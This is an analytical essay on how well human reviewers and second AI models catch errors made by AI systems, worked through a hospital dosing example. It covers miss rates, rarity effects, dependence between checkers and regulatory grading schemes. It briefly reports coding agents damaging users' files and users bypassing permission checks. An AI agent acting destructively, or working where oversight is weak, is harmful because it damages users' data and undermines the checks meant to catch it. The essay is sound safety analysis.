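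Approval rates from real use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but careful reviewers would also have a high approval rate if nearly all requests were safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything by habit, although many of those rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than an error in the plan.

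Some users remove the human barrier altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If the testers' PFD of 0.86 held in the other three quarters, and the dangerous commands were spread evenly, the overall PFD would be about 0.90. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the user approved a request that didn't make its effect clear, such as an instruction to run a script whose contents the user couldn't see. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

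Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, which is not a significant difference. Care in one kind of checking evidently doesn't carry over to another. A pharmacist might closely check every dose an AI system suggests and still approve its requests to update patients' records without close review.

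People may miss errors without knowing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and remained confident while missing defects that triggered no warning. They ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

| Task | Reviewers | Approximate PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing written cases, 3 of 6 recommendations wrong | 22 physicians | 0.38 |
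| Classifying heart sounds, all 10 AI answers wrong | 48 physicians and students | 0.42 |
| Rating mammograms, 12 of 40 suggestions wrong | 27 radiologists | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| Approving replies to patients, 4 of 18 drafts wrong | 20 physicians | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Approving an agent's commands, one dangerous | 1,053 paid testers | 0.86 |

None of these failure rates is close to 0.1, the rate usually assumed for a person responding to an alarm. If the hospital's pharmacists failed at rates in this range, four to nine of the ten lethal proposals a year would reach patients, causing 0.4 to 0.9 deaths a year. The hospital is prepared to accept 0.001 deaths a year.

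### Misses and false rejections

A pharmacist could reach a PFD of 0 by rejecting every dose, but then no patient would get medicine. Any measured PFD therefore depends partly on how many good outputs the reviewer is willing to reject.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, describes this trade-off. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain the theory's two parts in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell the two kinds of case apart. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before deciding that something is there.

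Suppose each proposal makes the pharmacist suspicious to some degree. Among good proposals, suspicion follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among lethal ones, it follows the same distribution shifted up by d′. The pharmacist rejects a proposal when suspicion exceeds a threshold t.

Share of lethal proposals missed (PFD) = Φ(t − d′)

Share of good proposals rejected = 1 − Φ(t)

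Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table shows the results for a sensitivity of 3.

| Threshold t | PFD | Good proposals rejected | Needless rejections per 100,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.48 | 0.3 | 0.7% | 670 |
| 1.72 | 0.1 | 4.3% | 4,300 |
| 0.67 | 0.01 | 25% | 25,000 |
| −0.09 | 0.001 | 54% | 54,000 |

The last row is the hospital's requirement for lethal doses. To meet it just by being more suspicious, this pharmacist would have to reject more than half of all good doses. Prescribers would stop taking the pharmacist's calls at a much lower rejection rate. The hospital could instead make lethal doses easier to tell apart from good ones, for example with better information on the screen or more time per proposal. Keeping needless rejections at 4.3% while reaching a PFD of 0.001 would require a sensitivity of about 4.8.

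A sensitivity of 3 is also high compared with the heart-sound experiment. In the first block, the AI was right on nine of the ten recordings, but participants were wrong on 18.5% of them. Even if every participant missed the AI's one error, that would explain only 10 percentage points, so they must have rejected between about a tenth and a fifth of the AI's correct answers. If they used the same threshold in the last block, where they caught 58% of the errors, their sensitivity was between 1 and 1.5.

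A person can make a good system worse. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the combinations did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two working alone. That average covers all kinds of decisions, so a hospital can't derive a PFD from it. A pharmacist who stopped every lethal dose but also rejected many harmless ones might lower overall accuracy and still be an excellent barrier.

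Other studies show both kinds of mistake. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* tested physicians who classified deposits in neck arteries with help from the language model DeepSeek-R1. With this help, junior physicians made their most common error in 21 cases instead of 88, but they also changed 33 of their 800 readings from right to wrong. Those 33 are 4.1% of all readings, but the PFD isn't 0.041 because not all 800 readings were demands.

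In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists were too reluctant to follow the AI. When they read heart ultrasounds without help, their misdiagnosis rate for severe narrowing of the aortic valve was 20.6%. The AI flagged every severe case, yet with its help their rate improved only slightly. Warning staff about automation bias could make this mistake more likely if it makes them more suspicious of everything the system produces.

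### Why people miss what is rare

People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it seldom appears, which is called the low-prevalence effect or rarity effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

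*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect extends beyond laboratory volunteers to radiologists, American airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards. It also affects people who label data to train AI systems. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individual labellers missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items were targets.

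The main cause is a change in the criterion. Sensitivity stays about the same, but people come to need more evidence before deciding that a target is present, so they raise fewer false alarms and miss more targets. They also stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching X-ray images of baggage look at fewer objects in each image when threats are rare. Similarly, a pharmacist who almost never finds anything wrong may glance at the dose and approve it without looking at the kidney test.

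Telling people to slow down doesn't stop them from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven countermeasures that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forced delays and searching in pairs. Only one helped people find more rare targets, and it also caused more false alarms. It gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right.

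It is less clear how strong the effect would be in a pharmacy. According to Caruso and colleagues, recent experiments with road hazards and with images of blood cells found the effect only when people received feedback on their answers. People may learn to expect nothing because they are repeatedly told that nothing was there. Pharmacists get little feedback of this kind, so their criterion may shift less. However, the experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed had targets in at least 1% of cases. The hospital's lethal errors are a hundred times rarer than that, and the effect may keep growing below 1%.

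Attention also fades during a long watch, a problem known as loss of vigilance. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A proposed dose stays on the screen too, so a pharmacist whose attention wanders for a minute can go back to it, but an engineer watching an AI system run a plant may not get a second chance. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, warns that people who are out of the loop know less about what is happening and take over less well.

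### A better AI and a worse checker

The rarity effect means that improving an AI system can make the person who checks it less reliable. Suppose an update to the dosing system cuts lethal proposals from ten a year to one. The pharmacist, who used to miss 10% of them, now expects them less and misses 30%.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal proposals per year | 10 | 1 |
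| Pharmacist's PFD | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lethal doses approved per year | 1 | 0.3 |
| Deaths per year | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Required PFD | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Deaths fall by 70% after the update, but a hospital that assumed the pharmacist was still as good as before would expect a fall of 90%, to 0.01 deaths a year. It might then cancel another safeguard because of an improvement it had only partly achieved. The pharmacist still falls short of the requirement by a factor of 30, down from 100.

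The tripling is an assumption, but signal detection theory gives a reason to take it seriously. Someone who wants to minimise the total cost of both kinds of mistake should use this threshold:

t = d′ ÷ 2 + (1 ÷ d′) × ln(good proposals per lethal one × cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of a miss)

If lethal proposals become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the best threshold rises by ln(10) ÷ d′. With a sensitivity (d′) of 3, the threshold rises by 0.77, from 1.72 to 2.49, and the PFD rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A pharmacist who missed three times the share of lethal doses after the update could therefore be responding sensibly to a better system, given how they weigh a missed error against a needless phone call, rather than being lazy or tired.

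An update makes patients less safe only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the AI error rate falls. If the update had only halved the lethal proposals and the miss rate had still tripled, 1.5 lethal doses a year would have got past the check instead of one. But the formula predicts that halving the lethal proposals would raise the miss rate much less, from 0.1 to about 0.15. Updates should therefore usually make patients safer, as long as people adjust only to the error rate and don't stop checking altogether.

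### Whether higher stakes make people more careful

In the same formula, greater harm from a miss can exactly offset the rarity of errors. If lethal errors became ten times rarer but the pharmacist came to regard missing one as ten times worse, the threshold would stay the same.

A purely economic calculation also favours careful checking. In the model from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which weighs costs much as the Hand formula does, a full check is worthwhile if the error rate is higher than the cost of the check divided by the cost of a missed error. On the hospital's earlier figures, two minutes of a pharmacist's time cost $2.50 and a missed lethal dose costs $1 million on average, so a check that reliably found lethal doses would pay for itself even if only one proposal in 400,000 were lethal. The dosing system proposes lethal doses at 40 times that rate, and would still propose them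 at four times that rate after the update.

People don't necessarily behave this way. The experiment on the model used an AI reviewer rather than people, and the reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common. A pharmacist also doesn't pay financially for the death, but does feel the pressure of a growing queue.

Experiments on reward suggest that stakes affect how well people find targets, though less than rarity does. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. When reward favoured one target and frequency favoured another, frequency had the stronger effect. Points in an experiment matter far less than a patient's life, but radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets, even though they know that lives depend on their work.

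Wu and colleagues found that higher stakes went with less careful review among the software developers they surveyed. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of seven types of action without close review more often than the others did. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were also more likely to approve something without close review (70% against 43%). Neither result shows that higher stakes cause carelessness, because developers in safety-critical work may differ in other ways, such as how much they rely on agents, and all the answers are self-reports. There is also some evidence in the survey that developers are more careful with riskier actions. Only 21% often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

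Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This may be good advice, but the company's own experiment doesn't support it, since the testers missed most of the clearly dangerous commands. Justifying the recommendation would require evidence that people catch far more when they know the stakes are high.

The hospital should tell its pharmacists which proposals could be lethal, because this gives them a reason to lower their threshold for those drugs. It shouldn't assume a lower PFD for lethal errors than for minor ones just because lethal errors do more harm.

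### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Some features of these experiments make people look better at catching errors than they would be at work. The clearest is that errors were far more common. In the medical experiments for which a PFD can be estimated, between a fifth and all of the AI outputs were wrong, whereas one in 10,000 of the hospital's proposals is lethal. If the rarity effect applies, pharmacists would miss a larger share of errors than the participants did. Schlicker and colleagues add that fatigue, competing demands and time pressure probably make oversight harder in a real clinic, and that long experience with an accurate system may increase trust in it.

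Other features of these experiments make people look worse at catching errors. Participants in the heart-sound experiment couldn't examine the patient or see any vital signs, and the physicians treating an invented disease couldn't draw on their medical knowledge. A pharmacist has the patient's record and published dose limits, and can phone to check a prescription. A tenfold overdose of a familiar opioid might also be much easier to recognise than a faint heart murmur.

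People at work can also ignore the AI, which experiments rarely capture. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies to patients that AI drafted for them. An error in an unused draft harms no patient, so the simulation's PFD of about 0.7 would overstate the harm unless the hospital counted only the drafts that staff relied on. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* describes a large British trial in which many doctors didn't use an AI stethoscope consistently. Giving it to clinics didn't significantly increase diagnoses of heart failure overall. The hospital's pharmacists have less freedom to ignore the dosing system, since every prescription passes through it.

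The experimental PFDs also average over the errors the researchers chose to plant, and none of the figures in the table separates lethal errors from trivial ones. The hospital can reasonably expect its pharmacists to stop some lethal doses, but it can't tell from these experiments whether they would stop a third of them or nearly all. That depends on how easily a pharmacist can spot the dosing system's errors in a minute and a half.

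## When one failure makes another more likely

A hospital may ask a second pharmacist to check a dose in case the first fails to notice that it is lethal. If each misses one lethal dose in ten, the pair misses one in 100 (1/10 × 1/10) only if the two checks are independent, meaning that the second pharmacist is no more likely to miss an error when the first has missed it. Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes another more likely.

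The formula for the required PFD also assumes independence, because it multiplies the PFDs of the other barriers. In the earlier calculation, a nurse with a PFD of 0.1 raised the pharmacist's required PFD for lethal doses from 0.001 to 0.01. But a nurse may check on a patient less often if a pharmacist has approved the dose. If the nurse fails half the time after the pharmacist has missed an error, the pharmacist's required PFD is 0.002 rather than 0.01.

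### How checks come to fail together

Automation bias means that an AI's error can itself mislead the reviewer, so the hospital can't use the error rate of a pharmacist working alone as the PFD. The experiments on AI errors measured people who had seen the wrong answer. Their PFDs already include this effect, and adding a correction would count it twice. Similarly, under *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), an analyst who has already raised the error probability for stress and time pressure usually needs no further correction.

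The reviewer and the AI system may also rely on the same wrong data. Suppose a child weighs 20 kg, or 44 pounds, and someone enters 44 in the kilograms field. The AI system proposes a dose for a 44 kg patient, and the pharmacist checks it against the record and finds that it fits. Four of the ten lethal proposals in the earlier breakdown came from a wrong weight. If the screen gave no other clue to the weight, a pharmacist who caught the other six every time would still have a PFD of 0.4, and adding a second pharmacist who looked at the same screen wouldn't lower it.

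Bridges and colleagues apply this reasoning to a storage tank that runs low because operators trusted its level gauge. They give no credit to an alarm driven by that gauge, because the gauge is part of the cause, but they might credit an operator who responds to a separate sensor.

Finally, two reviewers may rely on each other. The first reads less carefully because the second will also check, and the second trusts the first one's approval. Psychologists call this loss of effort in groups social loafing.

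### The nuclear handbook's formulas

The usual way to quantify dependence is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). THERP has five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the formula for each. In the table, N is the second checker's PFD if the two checks are independent, and the last two columns assume that both checkers have a PFD of 0.1.

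| Dependence | Second checker's PFD after a first miss | Result for N = 0.1 | PFD of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Yang and Park combine the five formulas into one, where *a* is the degree of dependence:

PFD after a first miss = a + (1 − a) × N

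The value of *a* is 0 for zero dependence, then 5%, about 14%, 50% and 100% for each higher level in turn. One way to read the formula is that the second checker is certain to miss a share *a* of what the first checker misses and performs as usual on the rest.

This limits how much a better second checker can help. Under high dependence, even a checker who never missed an error when working alone would miss half of those that got past the first checker. If the hospital replaced a second pharmacist whose PFD was 0.1 with one whose PFD was 0.01, the pair's PFD would fall only from 0.055 to 0.051. Keeping the same pharmacist and reducing the dependence from high to low would lower it to 0.0145.

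The levels are educated guesses. Yang and Park point out that the levels had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years, although the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, so every pair was above THERP's moderate level.

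Those estimates are probably too high, because only 12 to 16 students attempted each pair of actions and at least one student failed both actions in every pair listed. The students were also doing two tasks in a row, which differs from checking someone else's work.

Analysts disagree about whether to assume dependence when they have no data. The handbook treats complete independence between a worker and a checker as very unusual. Whaley and Kelly argue that independence is normal for whole tasks, as opposed to single steps such as turning a switch, and that analysts should have to justify assuming dependence. They attribute dependence to a mistaken mindset that persists from one task to the next, which new information can correct. The handbook's assumption seems safer for two pharmacists approving the same dose on the same screen, because no new information arrives between the two checks.

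### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double check, each nurse compares the medicine with the prescription without the other telling them what to expect. In a primed check, one nurse first tells the other something, such as the name of the drug, and the second nurse may then see what they expect.

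A randomised simulation published in 2026 tested independent double checks with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses prepared medicines that contained planted errors, checking sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs. The first two columns of figures in the table come from the trial. The other two are calculated with the formulas above, assuming that both nurses in a pair would have missed the same share of errors if they had checked alone.

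| Nurses | Errors missed by one nurse | Errors missed by a pair | Expected from an independent pair | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34% | 22% | 11% | 49% |
| Experienced | 37% | 18% | 14% | 17% |
| Under five years' experience | 27% | 33% | 7% | No benefit from pairing |

Overall, the second nurse helped about as much as THERP predicts for high dependence, although the procedure was supposed to make the checks independent. Experienced nurses came close to moderate dependence. Among early-career nurses, pairs did no better than one nurse. Social loafing may explain part of this, since these nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair.

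Independent checks are rare on real wards. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of them, but only 36 received one, and 3,296 received a primed check instead. Where the check was required, double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100 and the rest had 71, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Where the check was optional, double-checked doses had fewer errors, 29 per 100 against 37. A nurse who asks for help because something seems doubtful may get a more careful check than one who is following a rule, though the doses and nurses in the two groups also differed.

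Other studies have also had mixed results. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) reported that 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked found the planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs assigned to single checks. The gain was large, but two thirds of the double-checking pairs still failed. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. This 29% reduction is far smaller than the tenfold reduction that a second checker with an independent PFD of 0.1 would provide.

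The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. In its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, agreed that high-quality studies were lacking but still recommended using double checks judiciously. The two positions are compatible, and the 2026 trial has since supported both by finding that independent checks can work, but not for everyone.

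### Whether severe harm calls for a second signature

Organisations often respond to severe harm by requiring another signature, and the EU AI Act requires two people to check some biometric identifications. If the hospital's pharmacists performed like the nurses in the trial, one pharmacist would let through 34% of the ten lethal doses proposed each year, causing 0.34 deaths. A pair would let through 22%, causing 0.22 deaths.

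In the trial, the double check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. At $75 an hour, five more minutes of paid time for each of the hospital's 10,000 high-risk proposals would cost about $62,500 a year. At the hospital's value of $10 million per death prevented, the benefit is over $1 million, so the second check is well worth having. But it isn't enough to meet the hospital's requirement, because the pair's PFD of 0.22 is more than 200 times the required 0.001.

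Double-checking all 100,000 proposals would cost ten times as much as double-checking only those for high-risk drugs, and would prevent no more deaths if all the lethal errors involve those drugs. The Sydney hospital's double checks took about 133 hours of the checking nurses' time a day and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

Each extra signature helps less than the one before. If three pharmacists with a PFD of 0.1 each were independent, they would meet the hospital's requirement exactly. But Whaley and Kelly describe a rule from the SPAR-H method that an analyst should normally assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third. The rule applies when checkers look over one another's shoulders and their relationship matters. Under those minimum levels, the three pharmacists would together have a PFD of 0.013, which would allow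 13 times as many deaths as the hospital will accept.

A second signature may also do little more than spread responsibility. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* reports that many practitioners see sharing responsibility as the main purpose of the check, but the check protects the patient only if the second person looks for the error. In the simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, although hospitals commonly require a second person to check this kind of drug. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive.

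The hospital should require a second check only where the harm is severe and the second pharmacist has the time, experience and information to find errors the first missed. Until it has measured how often the second pharmacist finds those errors, it shouldn't lower the pair's assumed PFD just because a second pharmacist signed the form.

### A second AI as the checker

A second AI system costs less than a second pharmacist and doesn't get tired or leave the work to a colleague, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

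*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured this for pairs of models from a set of 15 open-weight language models judging the same claims, and found a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. For two equally reliable checkers, the ordinary correlation coefficient equals the *a* in Yang and Park's formula, so 0.25 lies between THERP's moderate and high levels. According to the study, errors may correlate more when one model judges another's text, as a checker of AI output would.

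When errors are rare, even a modest correlation between them makes a check much weaker. Suppose a supplier offers a second dosing model that, like the first, proposes a lethal dose once in 10,000 times. If the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 100 million proposals. With a correlation of 0.25, the second model would also be wrong on about a quarter of the first one's lethal proposals, so its PFD as a checker would be about 0.25 even though it is 99.99% accurate. Nobody has shown that the correlation is the same for errors this rare, but the supplier's accuracy figure alone can't rule it out.

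The hospital could have the second model calculate each dose and flag any disagreement. This would catch the shared failures in which the two models propose different wrong doses, and how often that happens depends on the task. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), an analysis of over 350 models found that when two models both erred on one benchmark leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Most of those questions were multiple choice, so the share for doses could be much lower, unless both models had used the same wrong patient weight.

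Choosing a model from another developer should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were substantially more correlated when the models shared a developer or base architecture. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the defects found in two reviews overlapped by 52% when the same model did both, and by 37% to 46% when different models did them. These figures measure overlap in the defects found, not in those missed, so they are only indirect evidence about the PFD.

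AI judges of different types may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, at grading against set criteria, and found that their errors were correlated. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when instructed to avoid the overly literal reading that the decision model's developer had warned about.

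Correlations were also higher among more accurate models, so the problem may grow as AI improves. Stronger models' errors may also be harder to catch. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models that are now more than a year old on mathematical proofs. All three models it examined as checkers had more difficulty finding errors in proofs written by the two stronger models.

A person and an AI checker might complement each other better than two AI systems, but the gain has limits. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* uses a standard result from probability that two checkers together miss at most the share of errors that the better one misses alone, and at least the product of their PFDs unless each tends to catch what the other misses. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, people had a PFD of 0.86 for dangerous commands and the automated check had a PFD of 0.11. Together they would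 miss between 9.5% and 11% of those commands, so the people would add very little unless they were good at finding the particular ones that the automated check missed.

### Making checks less dependent

Giving the second checker separate evidence is the most promising remedy, because it also works when the first checker did nothing wrong. Whaley and Kelly give the example of a nuclear plant losing coolant while shut down. Operators might disbelieve the reading that showed the level falling, but once it dropped far enough, the pumps would begin to fail and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly judge that this would force the operators to reconsider, so they assign zero dependence to the operators' next action. Yang and Park's simulator data offer preliminary support, with dependence 26 percentage points lower when students performed the two actions in different areas of the display.

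In the hospital, a nurse could weigh the child again before the first dose. If this caught nine in ten of the wrong weights, those errors would contribute 0.04 to the overall PFD instead of 0.4, a reduction the pharmacist could not achieve however carefully they checked the screen.

The evidence for hiding the first checker's answer is weaker. A simulation with ten chemotherapy nurses tested a checklist designed to make them read the settings on an infusion pump before they looked at the prescription. They caught 48 of 60 errors in the settings with the new checklist and 51 of 60 with the old one. The researchers concluded that the new checklist had only moved the bias to the next step, when the nurses compared their completed checklist with the prescription. In the heart-sound experiment, hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer had judged the case didn't clearly help either. If the hospital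 hides the first pharmacist's verdict but leaves the AI's dose on the screen, the same number can still mislead both pharmacists.

Checkers with different training may notice different things. The nuclear handbook advises analysts to assume more dependence between people of similar status, training and responsibility. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, physicians were more likely to notice a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates. This supports the idea, but the study didn't test mixed pairs, so it doesn't show how much a hospital would gain from using them.

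In the chemotherapy simulation, adding a line that told nurses to compare the patient's armband with the medicine label raised detection of identity errors from 15% to 80%. A general prompt to stop and ask whether the order made sense had no effect, and the nurses caught none of the 30 errors that required clinical judgement. A lethal AI proposal may be an error of that kind, where the label matches the order but the order is wrong. The second pharmacist should therefore have a specific task, such as recalculating the dose from a newly measured weight and the laboratory's own kidney result, because comparing the approved order with the label would not reveal the error.

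## Requirements graded by severity

Graded requirements set stricter conditions on the human task as the harm from a miss gets worse. A hospital can demand that pharmacists have more training, time and information to check drugs that could kill a patient than to check drugs that could cause a day of nausea. It can do this without knowing how often its pharmacists miss lethal doses. Graded requirements appeal to regulators partly because an inspector can check training records and staffing levels much more easily than a PFD.

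### Assuming that the person always fails

A nuclear plant may want to change what its operators do, for example by having somebody open a valve that used to open automatically. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then has to decide how closely to examine the change. Under the NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764, 2007), reviewers measure the importance of an action by assuming the operator always fails at it.

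Analysts set the human error probability to 1 and recalculate how often the reactor core would be damaged. They call the result the risk achievement worth.

Risk achievement worth = core damage frequency if the person always fails ÷ core damage frequency with the usual error probability

Suppose the expected frequency of core damage at a plant is 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years. If the operators never opened the valve, it would be 0.00012, or about once in 8,300 years, so the risk achievement worth is 6. The NRC separates high from medium importance at roughly one core damage event in 10,000 years if the action always fails, and medium from low at roughly one in 100,000. This action is therefore of high importance.

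The assumption guards against wishful thinking. The NRC describes a plant that replaces an automatic component of proven reliability with a person it only presumes is reliable. If the plant gives that person a low error probability, the calculated risk hardly changes and the replacement looks harmless. Software engineers have a similar convention. A presentation to the NDIA, an American defence industry association, cites a military handbook that sets the probability of a software error to 1 unless some analysis supports a lower figure.

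Risk achievement worth can understate the importance of an action that already fails often, because assuming it always fails adds little risk. Reviewers therefore also calculate the Fussell-Vesely importance, which is the share of the core damage frequency that comes from accidents involving the person's failure. If the estimated error probability is too low, the first measure will be too high and the second too low. Reviewers use whichever measure gives the stricter level, so a bad estimate is less likely to make them overlook an important action.

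The hospital can't copy the ratio directly. If its pharmacists had a PFD of 0.1, their total failure would multiply both deaths and days of nausea by ten, so the ratio would make the two checks look equally important. The NRC avoids this problem by counting only very severe events. The hospital could instead divide the harm it would expect with no check by the harm it is prepared to accept. This gives the required risk reduction factors calculated earlier, 1,000 for lethal errors and 10 for minor ones, and the hospital can work them out without knowing how reliable its pharmacists are.

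The NRC also tells reviewers to treat dependent actions as a group. Suppose a nurse would rescue nine in ten of the patients who would otherwise die. If the hospital assumed that only the pharmacist failed, it would expect 0.1 deaths a year. But if the nurse relies on the same patient record as the pharmacist, the hospital should assume that both fail and expect one death a year.

### Matching the review to the importance

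The three levels of importance determine how much the plant has to show before the NRC accepts the change.

| Level | What the NRC reviews |
|---|---|
| I (high) | Eleven topics, including past problems, task analysis, staffing, displays, procedures, training, tests with operators, and monitoring afterwards |
| II (medium) | Similar topics in less depth, with more freedom in how the plant gathers its evidence |
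| III (low) | Whether the action belongs in this level and the plant still complies with regulations |

Reviewers can move an action up or down one level to account for factors that aren't reflected in the numbers. They consider whether the task is new, whether people have less time for it, whether a less qualified person now does it, and whether the displays have changed. Several of these would apply to a hospital that had just installed a dosing system.

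For Level I, the NRC expects tests with more than one crew, made up of the people who will do the job rather than trainers or engineers. The plant must consider minimum staffing as well as a normal shift. It also needs a way to notice declining performance before it affects safety. The NRC suggests a second check as one defence against human error, though the trial with nurses suggests that this defence is less effective than it appears.

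Some Level I actions may not be acceptable. The NRC generally doesn't want them, although existing plants have some, such as switching the source of emergency cooling water in certain reactors. A hospital using this approach might set Level I at a required risk reduction factor above 100. Checking for lethal doses would fall in Level I, and the hospital's managers would have to explain why they were relying on a person at all.

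For a temporary change, reviewers multiply the added risk by the time it will last. If a staff shortage stopped the hospital's checks for two weeks, the hospital could expect about 0.04 deaths in that time, nearly 40 times what it accepts in a year. The NRC warns that judging only this total could permit a very large but brief increase in risk.

Even a thorough review doesn't establish a failure rate. If three crews all pass a simulator test, that shows the task is feasible, but not that crews would fail only once in 1,000 attempts. The NRC accepts this limit and bases its final decision on both the risk figures and the human factors evidence.

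### The military control matrix

In MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense grades the software instead of the person. It combines the four severity categories with five categories of control, which describe how much the software can do before somebody or something else can intervene. A tutorial from the NDIA summarises them:

- autonomous software controls hardware with no possibility of safe intervention;
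- semi-autonomous software leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene;
- redundant fault tolerant software issues commands that somebody or something else must complete;
- influential software supplies safety-related information for decisions;
- the remaining software has no effect on safety.

The software-testing company LDRA explains that each combination gives a criticality index, which sets the minimum "level of rigor" for analysing and testing the software.

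| Control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. At index 4 they only have to do safety-specific testing, and at index 5 they only have to confirm the classification.

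The hospital should treat the dosing system as semi-autonomous, which raises the index for lethal errors from 2 to 1. Although the pharmacist must complete the system's command, the fuller definition of redundant fault tolerant, in another document from the NDIA, also requires redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazard, with enough fault detection to prevent harm if the software fails. One pharmacist reading the same record as the AI system doesn't meet that definition.

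This classification matters because involving a person reduces the work required on the software. A supplier could add an approval button, move down a row in the matrix and skip part of the analysis, while the matrix sets no requirement for the person who presses the button. An organisation that uses the matrix should apply the reduction only when it places a matching requirement on that person. Otherwise, human approval makes the software requirement easier to meet without evidence that the approval prevents harm.

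The categories are still in use, and the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement for one of its test centres, only relabels them A to E. The army has begun to adapt its own version for AI. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, marks the criteria for severity and control as needing changes and warns that existing hazard analyses may be ill suited to such flexible systems. Mutuel's office expected to assess AI systems ranging from assistants to ones that act by themselves but allow a human override. It did not expect to assess any that nobody can override.

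### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

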